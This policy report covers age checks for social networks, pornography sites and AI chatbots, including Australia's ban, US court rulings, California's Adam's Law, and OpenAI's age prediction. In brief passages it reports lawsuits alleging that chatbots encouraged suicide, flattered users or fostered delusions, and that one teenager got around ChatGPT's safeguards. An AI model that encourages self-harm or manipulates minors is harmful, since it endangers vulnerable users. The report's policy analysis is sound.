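Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. By March they had blocked more than 300,000 others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that Meta alone says it has removed access to over 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts.

The number of children who lost access must be far lower. Australia has only about two and a half million children aged 8 to 15, and many of them never had an account. Others had several, and the platforms also had to close accounts that nobody was using. Surveys give a better idea of the effect:

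| Who answered | What they reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 | Child has an account of their own | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| 803 children aged 10 to 15 | Has an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| The same children | Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| The same children | Feels left out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The parents answered in January and February 2026 and had to recall the situation before the law. The children's answers come from a two-year study that eSafety is running with Stanford University. Researchers questioned the children in March and April and compared the results with a survey from the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

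The share of children with an account fell by more than a third according to parents, but by a fifth according to the children themselves. The two sets of answers cover different ages, which may explain some of the difference. But eSafety found that parents had become less aware of their children's social media use, especially by girls and 10- to 12-year-olds, so parents may have left out some accounts that their children no longer mention. The children's answers are therefore probably more reliable.

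According to parents surveyed by eSafety, about seven in ten children who had an account before the law still had one on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok. Of the parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% said this was because the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

Some platforms also made their checks easy to pass. They invited users who had given an age under 16 to prove that they were older, and let children repeat the same test until they passed. In the Australian government's trial, facial age estimation misclassified 38% of 13-year-olds as 16 or over. If attempts were independent, 76% of 13-year-olds would pass within three tries. The real figure would be lower, because the same face tends to produce similar estimates, but unlimited attempts still weaken the check.

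The law's penalties remain untested. eSafety opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of 2026. On 20 October the communications minister said that the regulator was preparing a court case against all five, but Stanciuc notes that it had not yet filed one. The law's flexible standard suits very different platforms, but it makes a breach slow to prove, because eSafety has to show which other steps each platform could have taken, how well they would have worked and what they would have cost.

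A rights group and Reddit are also challenging the law in Australia's High Court, where they argued in early November that it restricts political communication, ABC News reports. The UK government nevertheless plans its own ban on some social networks for under-16s and expects it to take effect in spring 2027.

### Four ways around a check

Children can avoid age checks by going to a site that doesn't have them, hiding their location with a VPN, using an adult's account or giving false evidence. In Ofcom's surveys, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around a highly effective age check and 5% said they had done so in the past year, though some children probably did not admit it.

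The best-measured way children get around age checks is by visiting sites that don't have them. These sites made up 47% of the pornography sites that children in the tracking study visited, and using them takes no technical skill.

VPNs attract more attention. The estimated number of people using VPN apps on their phones each day in the UK rose from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025 to 2.2 million after it. But this doesn't show how many children were evading the checks, because adults also use VPNs, whether to avoid showing a pornography site their face or passport, for privacy or security, or to watch foreign television. Download figures are even weaker evidence, because someone may install an app and never open it, or install it on two devices.

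A survey of 2,167 British children aged 11 to 17 helps to set an upper limit on children's share of the extra million daily VPN users. A quarter of those surveyed had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Britain has roughly 5.5 million children of that age, so 5% is about 275,000. Even if all of them had started after July 2025 and used a VPN every day, they would account for little more than a quarter of the extra users. If only half of the children who had used a VPN this way admitted it, the limit would rise to just over half.

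Nobody has a reliable count of borrowed accounts. Many services check only once, so a child can keep access for years after a parent or older sibling passes the check for them. Ofcom wants services to consider repeating the check after a new login or suspicious behaviour.

Some users try to pass age checks with forged driving licences or images of video-game characters held up to the camera. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell the checks, says such attacks are few and usually succeed only where a service has weakened its safeguards. Its members have an interest in making this claim, but Ofcom has no large sample that would contradict it.

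### Displacement or protection

Critics argue that age checks mainly drive people to riskier sites. Tech Policy Press reports that after Louisiana and other states passed age-check laws, some users turned to VPNs and others to sites that ignored the rules, where minors may find more extreme material. Ofcom cites US studies of searches and site visits that found the same shift.

In Britain, total use fell by a third. The sites without age checks that Ofcom tracked did not grow enough to offset the losses at other sites, so displacement to those sites explains at most part of the losses. Some of the missing visits were not counted, because the traffic data exclude people who were already connected to a VPN when they started browsing. Adults may also be watching less. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down.

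The traffic data don't show visitors' ages, so the evidence that the checks protect children has to come from the tracking study. Of 1,000 children like those in the sample, 80 would open a pornography site in a month. Forty of them would find only sites with an age check, and the other 40 would reach a site without one. At best, the checks stopped half of the children who tried, plus an unknown number who had given up trying. Winecoff and Cooper argue that a system should be judged by whether it meaningfully reduces risk, not by whether it stops every child. By that test, the British checks probably help younger and less determined children. They probably do less for 16-year-olds, who fall outside the study and use VPNs about twice as often as 11-year-olds.

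Australia's experience cannot yet show what age checks achieve on social networks, because so many children never faced one. MLex (2026) reports that the country's regulator, Julie Inman Grant, says the ban is meant to bring long-term cultural change rather than immediate results. The fall in the share of children who feel left out is a small sign of such change. But data published in August showed that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by only one percentage point.

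### What the US Supreme Court decided

Checks also burden adults, who have a right to see material that the law keeps from children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the pornography industry's trade association challenged the Texas law on that ground. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 on 27 June 2025.

Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion starts from the long-standing rule that a state may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults may lawfully see it. He reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. In his view, adults have a right to the material but not to obtain it without proving their age, so the burden on them is incidental to a restriction on minors.

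That conclusion determined how strictly the Court reviewed the law. Strict scrutiny, which the Court had applied to a federal law on online pornography in 2004, would have required Texas to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. Opponents could then have argued that filters on children's devices would achieve that aim while burdening adults less. The majority instead chose intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Texas could pass that test without proving that filters were worse, and it could start with pornography sites while leaving search engines and social networks alone. Evidence that some children get around the checks weakens a law's legal defense much less under this standard.

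Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, argued that the law directly burdens adults' speech because of its content, so strict scrutiny should apply. She thought Texas might still have won, but only if it showed that it could not protect children equally well while burdening adults' speech less.

The ruling covers material that is obscene for minors, and most social network posts are not. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social networks while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. The Texas case challenged the law as a whole before any trial, so a website or user could still object to a particular application, such as an age-check method that exposes visitors' identities. Texas had put the duty to check ages on websites, so the Court had no reason to decide whether a state could put it on an app store or operating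 system instead.

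## Age duties on AI chatbots

A chatbot writes its answers on request, whereas pornography sites and social networks mostly show existing material. The company behind a chatbot can therefore have it answer children differently, and much of the new law on chatbots requires this.

### Changing the conversation instead of blocking it

Usually only the company that runs the application has both the user's account and the conversation, as in the example of the 15-year-old and her companion app. OpenAI and Anthropic have both when people use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

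The company can store an age bracket with each account and look it up whenever a message arrives. For a 15-year-old but not an adult, its software might add an instruction that forbids romantic role-play, apply a stricter filter to the answer, leave out memories of earlier chats and count the minutes towards a daily limit.

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, according to a figure OpenAI published in October 2025 and cited in Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. If the rate is the same among teenagers, that is 1,500 in every million teenage users. An app store could remove ChatGPT from all of their phones, but it couldn't find those 1,500 users' conversations or offer anyone a crisis line. The application can do both, but only by analysing what users write. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New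 Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may end up processing and keeping sensitive information about users' mental health.

### California's move from "knows" to "determines"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, has applied since 1 January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

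The weakness of this law is the word "knows", because a company that never asks about age will seldom know it. US children's privacy law has had the same problem for years because it also depends on actual knowledge. Transformer explains that companies have been able to rely on a ticked box under that law.

On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law to replace the provisions on minors. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child.

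An operator that determines age starts with the age signal that California will require phones and other devices to provide. A chatbot opened in a web browser may get no signal. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the operator must then have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. Draft regulations accept facial estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, and reject self-declaration.

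The other choice, not determining age, would be hard to sell to adults. The operator would have to apply the defaults for children to every user until it actually knew that the user was an adult. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults, which only a parent can change: no memory of earlier conversations, no push notifications, and at most one hour per session and two hours a day.

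The law also requires an operator to take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from behaving in 14 ways with children. These include simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support and helping the child hide their use from a parent. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. These duties make sense only for a company that can see the conversation.

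Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that negligently left the time limit off for 10,000 children could owe $50 million. Families can sue over harm from a missing crisis protocol, default setting or safeguard, but only prosecutors can enforce the duty to determine age.

Adam's Law repeals the existing duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own rules on how to treat children don't start until 1 July. On a literal reading, operators will have to find out which users are children during those six months but will have few duties towards them.

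OpenAI supported the law. Earlier in the year, it and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but they paused it after child safety groups and others objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes Adam's Law as building on that proposal.

### Laws and bills elsewhere

| Rule | When protection applies | Check required | Remedy | Status in early December 2026 |
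|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | The operator knows the user is a minor | None | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | In force; its duties to minors end on 1 January |
| California, Adam's Law | The user is under 18, or the operator hasn't determined age | Device signal, or a reasonable determination | Penalties per child; lawsuits for actual harm | Signed; main duties start 1 July 2027 |
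| US, GUARD Act | The user of an AI companion is under 18 | "Reasonable age verification" | Includes criminal penalties for some sexual or self-harm content | Passed by committee, not by the Senate |
| Australia, online safety codes | The chatbot can produce sexual or self-harm material | Age assurance before access to the material | Civil penalties, up to A$49.5 million at the start | In force since March 2026 |
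| UK, Online Safety Act | The chatbot can produce pornography | "Highly effective" age assurance | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | In force; the government plans to cover more chatbots |

The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote in late June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), and appears not to have become law since. Congress also has rival proposals. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, setting up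 a clash with a House package that several senators consider "toothless".

States have moved faster. Eleven had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026), and legislators in 37 states have introduced nearly 126 bills this year (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Not all of these laws are in force yet. New York's has applied since November 2025, but it requires reminders and a suicide protocol for all users, so operators don't need to know anyone's age. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

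Colorado's new law goes furthest on age checks, requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not it resembles a companion. Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa will require parental tools for all account holders under 13, but for older minors only as appropriate to the risks, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Facial age estimation performed poorly at the age-13 threshold in the Australian government's trial.

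Under Australia's codes, a chatbot's duties depend on what it can produce. A companion app that can hold a sexual conversation must check users' ages before allowing one, while an app that can't has fewer duties. According to Ofcom, Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites, if users can share its output with one another or if it can generate pornography. A companion that only talks privately to one user and refuses sexual requests can fall outside the Act, even if it encourages a 13-year-old to depend on it. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would restrict what chatbots may produce for users of any age, but wouldn't by itself require age checks.

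### Why rules for stored content fit badly

An inspector can apply the one-third threshold in many US states' pornography laws by counting a website's pages. But as Tech Policy Press points out, a chatbot has no fixed set of content to count or screen in advance. The same question can produce different answers on different days, and almost any chatbot could produce a pornographic story if its safeguards failed.

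A regulator can instead test a chatbot by having adults or software pose as teenagers and counting the bad answers. If a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of finding at least one such answer, so about a third of such tests would find none. A teenager who had ten conversations a day would have a 97% chance of getting at least one within a year.

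Real failures are spread less evenly than this. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and a teenager in distress is more likely to have a long conversation than an inspector with a list of questions. Adam's Law takes this into account by requiring operators to have controls against the gradual weakening of a chatbot's safety measures before it can remember earlier conversations with a 16- or 17-year-old by default.

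Tech Policy Press discusses three alternatives to content thresholds: separate products for adults and minors, one product with filters that depend on the user's age, and duties to test for and reduce foreseeable risks. Adam's Law combines the second and third. It requires risk assessments before release and independent audits later, which suits chatbots because nobody can list all their possible outputs in advance. But the phrase "reasonable measures" leaves a lot for courts to decide.

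### When an assistant counts as a companion

An app that offers a virtual girlfriend is easy to classify. A general assistant is harder to classify because it may explain fractions to a pupil in the afternoon and console the same pupil about a break-up at night, with no change of product or settings.

California's definition depends on what a system can do. It covers an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong conclude that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, as are some video-game characters and voice assistants.

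Other bills define the chatbots they cover differently, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* notes that a product may be covered in one state but not in another. Technology companies have a lot of money at stake in the wording, and McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that they have been pressing states for rules that would exempt some of their main products.

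A definition limited to apps marketed as companions would exclude the case Adam's Law is named after. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to his parents. But a broad definition also has drawbacks, which depend on the duties it triggers. Under Adam's Law, a homework assistant that counts as a companion has to limit its hours and change how it interacts with users. Under the GUARD Act, it would have to turn teenagers away. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups call the GUARD Act's language too broad, and that ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects that the bill would deprive minors of chatbots that could serve as tutors or coaches. That objection is strong against a ban but much weaker against a duty to adjust the service.

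*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the same think tank, extends the criticism to age verification in general, which it describes as a method copied from social media, and favors transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards instead. But parental controls only help children whose parents set them up, and applying a safeguard to minors requires some estimate of who is a minor.

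### OpenAI's age prediction step by step

OpenAI began to roll out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The system works as follows:

1. The user states an age or birth date at sign-up. Someone who says they are under 18 gets the teenage version straight away.
2. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time. The company's current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that the user discusses.
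3. If the model predicts a minor, or OpenAI lacks the information to be confident, the account gets the more cautious version.
4. That version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. It also carries no advertising. Parents who link their account can set quiet hours and receive a warning if the system detects acute distress, but can't read the conversations.
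5. An adult whom the system has misjudged can appeal through Persona, which also checks documents for Anthropic, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and tells OpenAI the date of birth or an estimated age.

The age prediction can change, so an account that has had the adult version for a year may move to the teenage one. Its owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

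An adult wrongly classed as a teenager can still use ChatGPT for nearly everything, so it is reasonable to class users of uncertain age as minors even if many of those flagged are adults.

Children whom the model mistakes for adults are the greater problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point made this mistake with about 12% of minors. The rate may have fallen since, but OpenAI has not published it, so nobody outside the company can tell.

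The appeal can also let minors through. Where a selfie is enough, a 17-year-old whom the model has correctly identified as a minor can appeal using facial age estimation, which often can't distinguish 17 from 18. A smaller fault, according to the help page, is that some mobile app users see an age-verification option that doesn't work for their account.

### Character.AI and Anthropic

Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, chose to end open-ended chat for minors. In September 2025 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its chatbots, asked a Senate subcommittee for "proper age verification" to keep under-18s away from chatbots. The following month the company announced that it would gradually reduce the time minors could chat each day and end their access to open-ended chat by 25 November. They could still make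 stories and videos. Character.AI used its own age model and outside tools, including Persona, to identify minors.

Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. Users declare at sign-up that they are at least 18, and classifiers flag conversations in which a user claims to be younger. Anthropic reviews the flagged conversations and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. In December 2025 it said it was developing a classifier to detect less direct signs that a user is a minor.

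The three companies need different error rates because mistaking an adult for a minor has different consequences at each. The adult loses some content at OpenAI and the main reason to use the app at Character.AI, but at Anthropic can lose the account and the work in it. Anthropic therefore has to wait for stronger evidence before it acts, and will probably miss a 16-year-old who asks only about chemistry homework. That user also gets no teenage version, because Claude's consumer app is officially for adults only.

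### Lawsuits by families and states

Families began suing chatbot makers before most of these laws existed. Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, and a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlements left the main legal questions undecided, including whether a chatbot's output is a product or protected speech.

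Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, mentions seven lawsuits against the company that year over psychological harm. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards and that its terms did not allow under-18s to use the product without a parent's consent. OpenAI made this last argument while it was still building the system to identify users under 18.

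State attorneys general have sued chatbot companies under consumer protection law, which doesn't require a statute on chatbots. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

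The threat of liability seems to have worked faster than regulation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) recounts that OpenAI announced its age-prediction system on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued. OpenAI faced other pressures too. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots five days before the announcement, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans to offer erotica to verified adults, which gave the company a commercial reason to know users' ages.

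Lawsuits are a poor way to set a standard, though. They usually start after a child has been harmed, take years, and don't establish which check would have been good enough. They also work best against companies that can pay.

### Where the checks fail

Age prediction needs an account with a history. ChatGPT has let people ask questions without logging in since April 2024, and the model has little data for predicting these visitors' ages. A company could show them all the teenage version, but a two-hour daily limit would still be hard to enforce because they could clear their browser data and start again. The GUARD Act, as Hawley introduced it, would require every chatbot user to have an account, which would fix this problem and end anonymous use for adults.

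When people share an account, the age prediction system analyzes their combined activity. A father who plans meals in the morning and a daughter who talks about school at night may look like one adult with varied interests. Verification can make this worse, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has verified their age. If the father passes the check, OpenAI will no longer check the account for signs of a minor, even if his daughter keeps using it.

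Small apps built on another company's model have the legal duty but often lack the means to meet it. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that businesses that license a chatbot may have limited visibility into its design and limited control over it. A three-person companion app in California would have to assess the risks of a model that it didn't train and that the supplier can change. It wouldn't face an independent audit until at least 2032, because Adam's Law exempts operators with revenue below $500 million until then. The exemption saves small firms the large cost of an audit, but it also leaves the apps the public knows least about without outside scrutiny.

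The model developer can cover part of the gap by contract. Anthropic, for instance, lets business customers offer products to minors through its API only if they add safeguards such as age checks and content filters. But the developer depends on the app maker to tell it that minors are using the product. Small firms may also mishandle the data they collect to check age. The NYU centre points out that these firms have more reason than OpenAI to make money from age data, and that Character.AI's privacy terms allowed it to share users' data with advertising partners.

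Tech Policy Press expects some teenagers who dislike the restricted version to move to providers outside regulators' reach or to models that run on their own computers. A restricted version that still helps with homework and conversation gives them less reason to leave than a ban does. This doesn't hold for teenagers who mainly want what the restricted version removes, such as sexual role-play, which foreign companion sites offer without asking users' age.

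## Age signals from operating systems and app stores

ChatGPT's age-prediction model needs an account with some history, and a companion app built by three people probably has no such model. Either app could instead get the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system when it first opens, since somebody usually enters a birth date when setting up a phone. Several US states have written such signals into law, but they disagree about which company should be responsible and whether anyone should check the birth date.

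### How a birth date becomes an age bracket

1. Somebody sets up a device or an account and gives the user's birth date. The company may accept it as typed or ask for proof.
2. The company stores the date with the account, so it follows the user to a new phone.
3. An app requests the user's age bracket. The operating system or app store works it out from the stored date, so a child moves into the next bracket on her birthday without anyone updating the account.
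4. The app receives the bracket but not the date.
5. The app acts on the answer, for instance by switching off romantic role-play.

The company that sends the signal generally can't tell whether the app uses it. Winecoff and Cooper point out that when a user moves from one age bracket to the next, the change reveals information about their birth date. An app that checked the bracket every day would learn the exact date from that change.

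Apple introduced its interface, Declared Age Range, with the iPhone software of autumn 2025. An app can specify up to three age thresholds. If a companion app specifies 13, 16 and 18, it receives a 15-year-old's age range as 13 to 15, along with whether she or a parent declared her age. Families can normally refuse to share the range. Google's version, Play Age Signals, is part of its app store. It returns an age range and the status of the account, such as whether a parent supervises it. Google built it for places whose laws require such signals.

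### California's declared age

California's Digital Age Assurance Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and the state amended it in September 2026. The amended text, published by CalMatters (2026), covers operating systems that have an account set-up feature. Their providers must ask for the birth date or age of the device's primary user and let apps find out which of at least four age brackets the user is in: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. Providers have until 1 July 2027 to add a way to enter an age on devices already in use.

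The law doesn't require anyone to check the birth date. It is written on the assumption that an adult enters it, because it defines the account holder as someone aged 18 or over or the parent of a younger user. But a 15-year-old setting up her own phone has much more reason to lie than a father setting up his ten-year-old's first phone, and the provider doesn't have to find out who is entering the date.

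The Act changes more for app makers, who must request the signal when a user downloads and launches their app. From then on the law treats them as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if they ignore the signal. This makes it much harder for a company to plead ignorance under laws that protect only users it knows to be minors, such as California's first chatbot law.

An app maker that has "clear and convincing" internal information that the age signal is wrong must use that information instead. The examples in the law involve an account holder telling the company how old a child is. It is unclear whether an age estimate from a model like OpenAI's would count.

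The Act is not fully consistent with Adam's Law, the state's new chatbot law. Chatbot operators are supposed to start with the device signal, but draft regulations reject a birth date that the user types into the chatbot. A false birth date could therefore still count as evidence of age if it comes from the phone.

App makers must request an age signal even for apps that have no use for it, such as a calculator. Winecoff and Cooper criticise proposals that send age data to services that don't need it. The amendments forbid anyone to request a signal unless a law requires it, but the Act itself requires every app maker to request one, so the maker of a calculator app can still learn that a user is under 13.

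The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. But companies that make a good-faith effort to comply aren't liable for an erroneous signal, and probably nobody is liable if a child enters a false age.

### Verified age and parental consent in Texas, Utah and Alabama

Three other states put the main duty on app stores:

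| State | Who establishes the age | How | Parental consent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Operating system provider | Account holder enters a birth date or age | Not required | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Texas | App store | "Commercially reasonable" verification | For every download and in-app purchase | In force while an appeal continues |
| Utah | App store | Commercially available methods | Required | Main duties start 6 May 2027 |
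| Alabama | App store | Commercially available methods, or a system that meets the state's rules | Before a download | Starts 1 January 2027; a trade group has sued |

In California, the 15-year-old with the companion app could download it immediately, and the app would receive her age bracket. In Texas, the store would have to link her account to a parent's and block the download until the parent approved it. The parent would see the app's age rating, but could only allow or refuse the whole app.

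Parents can't approve apps in bulk. CCIA's *Application to Vacate Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), from a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, says that the Texas law requires a separate consent for every audiobook and film that a minor buys in an app. A teenager who made three requests a week would send over 150 a year to her parents, who might soon stop reading them.

Apple began applying the Texas rules on 4 June 2026, but only to new accounts, according to Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026). A 14-year-old who already had an Apple account that day doesn't face the check, so the check could take years to reach most teenagers. App makers have to support four Apple interfaces or risk a $10,000 penalty. These interfaces provide the user's age range and handle tasks such as asking a parent to approve a major change to an app and telling the app maker when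 a parent withdraws consent.

Utah passed the first of these laws in 2025 and has since rewritten it. According to *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, the new version also covers apps that come with the phone, and only private lawsuits can enforce it. A successful plaintiff can recover their actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

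The Utah law protects an app maker that relies in good faith on the store's finding about a user's age, unless the app maker actually knows that the finding is wrong. This gives the app maker a reason not to check users' ages itself. If its own check reveals that a 13-year-old has an adult account, it loses this protection.

Alabama's legislature passed its law unanimously in February 2026. The attorney general is still collecting views on how stores should verify age, and people can respond until 8 January (Everett 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*). That is a week after the law takes effect, so stores will probably have to choose a method before the state's rules are ready.

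### The court fight over the Texas law

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to start. The judge applied strict scrutiny and found the law probably unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended that ruling on 28 May and gave its reasons a week later.

In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit treated an app store listing as an offer of a commercial transaction, even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Laws on commercial speech face only intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that Texas had already passed with its age checks for pornography sites, and the court thought Texas would probably pass it again. The court also stressed that children who download apps have to accept contracts they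 cannot understand, including clauses that give up the right to sue. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join the reasoning.

In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, law professor Goldman objects that churches, schools and governments also give away apps, and that many free apps collect no private data, so their users give up neither money nor data. He adds that the Supreme Court accepted intermediate scrutiny for age checks on material that is obscene for minors, which most apps don't contain.

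Those objections are hard to answer. The court's point about unfair contracts would support a law on contracts with minors, but the Texas law also makes adults prove their age. CCIA observes that a Texan has to do so before downloading the *Wall Street Journal*, a weather app or a calculator. The state has a real interest in helping parents, and the law leaves the decision to them rather than banning anything, but it burdens far more lawful speech than the law on pornography sites did.

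The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, in one-sentence orders that gave no reasons (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The Fifth Circuit had heard arguments in the appeal itself by early August (Sellers, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, 2026), but appears not to have ruled by early December.

CCIA sued over Alabama's law in October. CCIA (2026) argues that the law would force all users to hand over personal data before they could use apps for politics, religion or education. Alabama is in a different federal circuit, so its courts don't have to follow the Fifth Circuit. CCIA dropped its suit in Utah after the state postponed the main duties in its law. A new challenge there may have to wait until a parent sues.

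Goldman sees no chance that Apple and Google would remove their Texas age checks if courts eventually struck down the law. The two companies never sued in their own names, and both took steps to comply before the Fifth Circuit had explained its decision.

### What Meta, Apple, Google and the verification firms want

Meta, X and Snap wrote to Alabama's legislators in support of the store law, and a Meta executive testified that "this is what parents want". Parents would rather give a child's age once, to the store, than to every app on the phone. Apple and Google are also easier to supervise than the developers of the nearly two million apps in Apple's store and the more than 1.8 million in Google's.

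A store check would also move much of the cost and legal risk from Meta to Apple and Google. Winecoff and Cooper attribute legislators' interest in the idea to sustained lobbying by online services, most notably Meta. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has also pressed for checks on the device. These companies' interests don't refute the argument for a single check, but an operating system that passes on a parent's answer would save families the same trouble without requiring everyone to verify their age at the store.

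Apple and Google fought the Alabama law, and their trade group is challenging the one in Texas. They have been more willing to accept California's approach, which *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes as supported by Big Tech. They probably prefer it because it asks them to provide an age form and an age signal, doesn't make them inspect IDs, and protects them if the age is wrong.

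Firms that sell age checks generally want the duty to check ages to stay with websites and apps, which are their customers. They argue that a device often has several users and that an age collected at set-up may be false. Both points are correct, but the firms would also lose business if every app could get a free age signal from the phone. At the median British price of 6 pence per check, the 69 million checks that Ofcom counted in half a year would be worth about £4 million.

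Not everyone wants a check at either layer. EFF, a digital rights group, considers even California's version unconstitutional.

### The Knight-Georgetown Institute's recommendations

The Institute's brief, by Winecoff and Cooper, concerns laws that require safer defaults for minors, such as a chatbot without sexual role-play, rather than laws that shut minors out. It recommends that app makers remain legally responsible for protecting minors, however they learn who is a minor, because the harm comes from the way an app works and only its maker can change that. Winecoff and Cooper compare the app maker to a restaurant, which must serve safe food even though it relies on farmers and distributors. They also expect age checks to improve more if app makers can choose between suppliers than if the law prescribes one source.

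If legislators want to involve the device as well, the Institute would require the operating system, but not app stores, to send the age signal. Apps already get information about the device from the operating system. A store is itself an app, and some software never passes through one. Duties designed around Apple and Google could also make it harder to compete with them. For example, some proposals require stores to act when the owner first sets up the phone, before a rival store could be installed.

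The operating system would send only broad age brackets, on request, to apps that are legally required to use them. The Institute would add technical safeguards, such as zero-knowledge proofs, where practical.

The Institute would limit the duty to mobile devices. In the United States, 95% of teenagers have access to a smartphone. In the UK, 90% of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds say their child goes online with a mobile phone, compared with 59% for a laptop. Phones are also harder to tamper with than desktop computers. To make desktops equally resistant, companies would have to restrict the software people can run on their own machines.

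This last recommendation suits social networks better than chatbots. Much of the evidence for it concerns notifications, endless feeds and teenagers checking their phones through the night. Chatbots work just as well on laptops, which many pupils use for homework.

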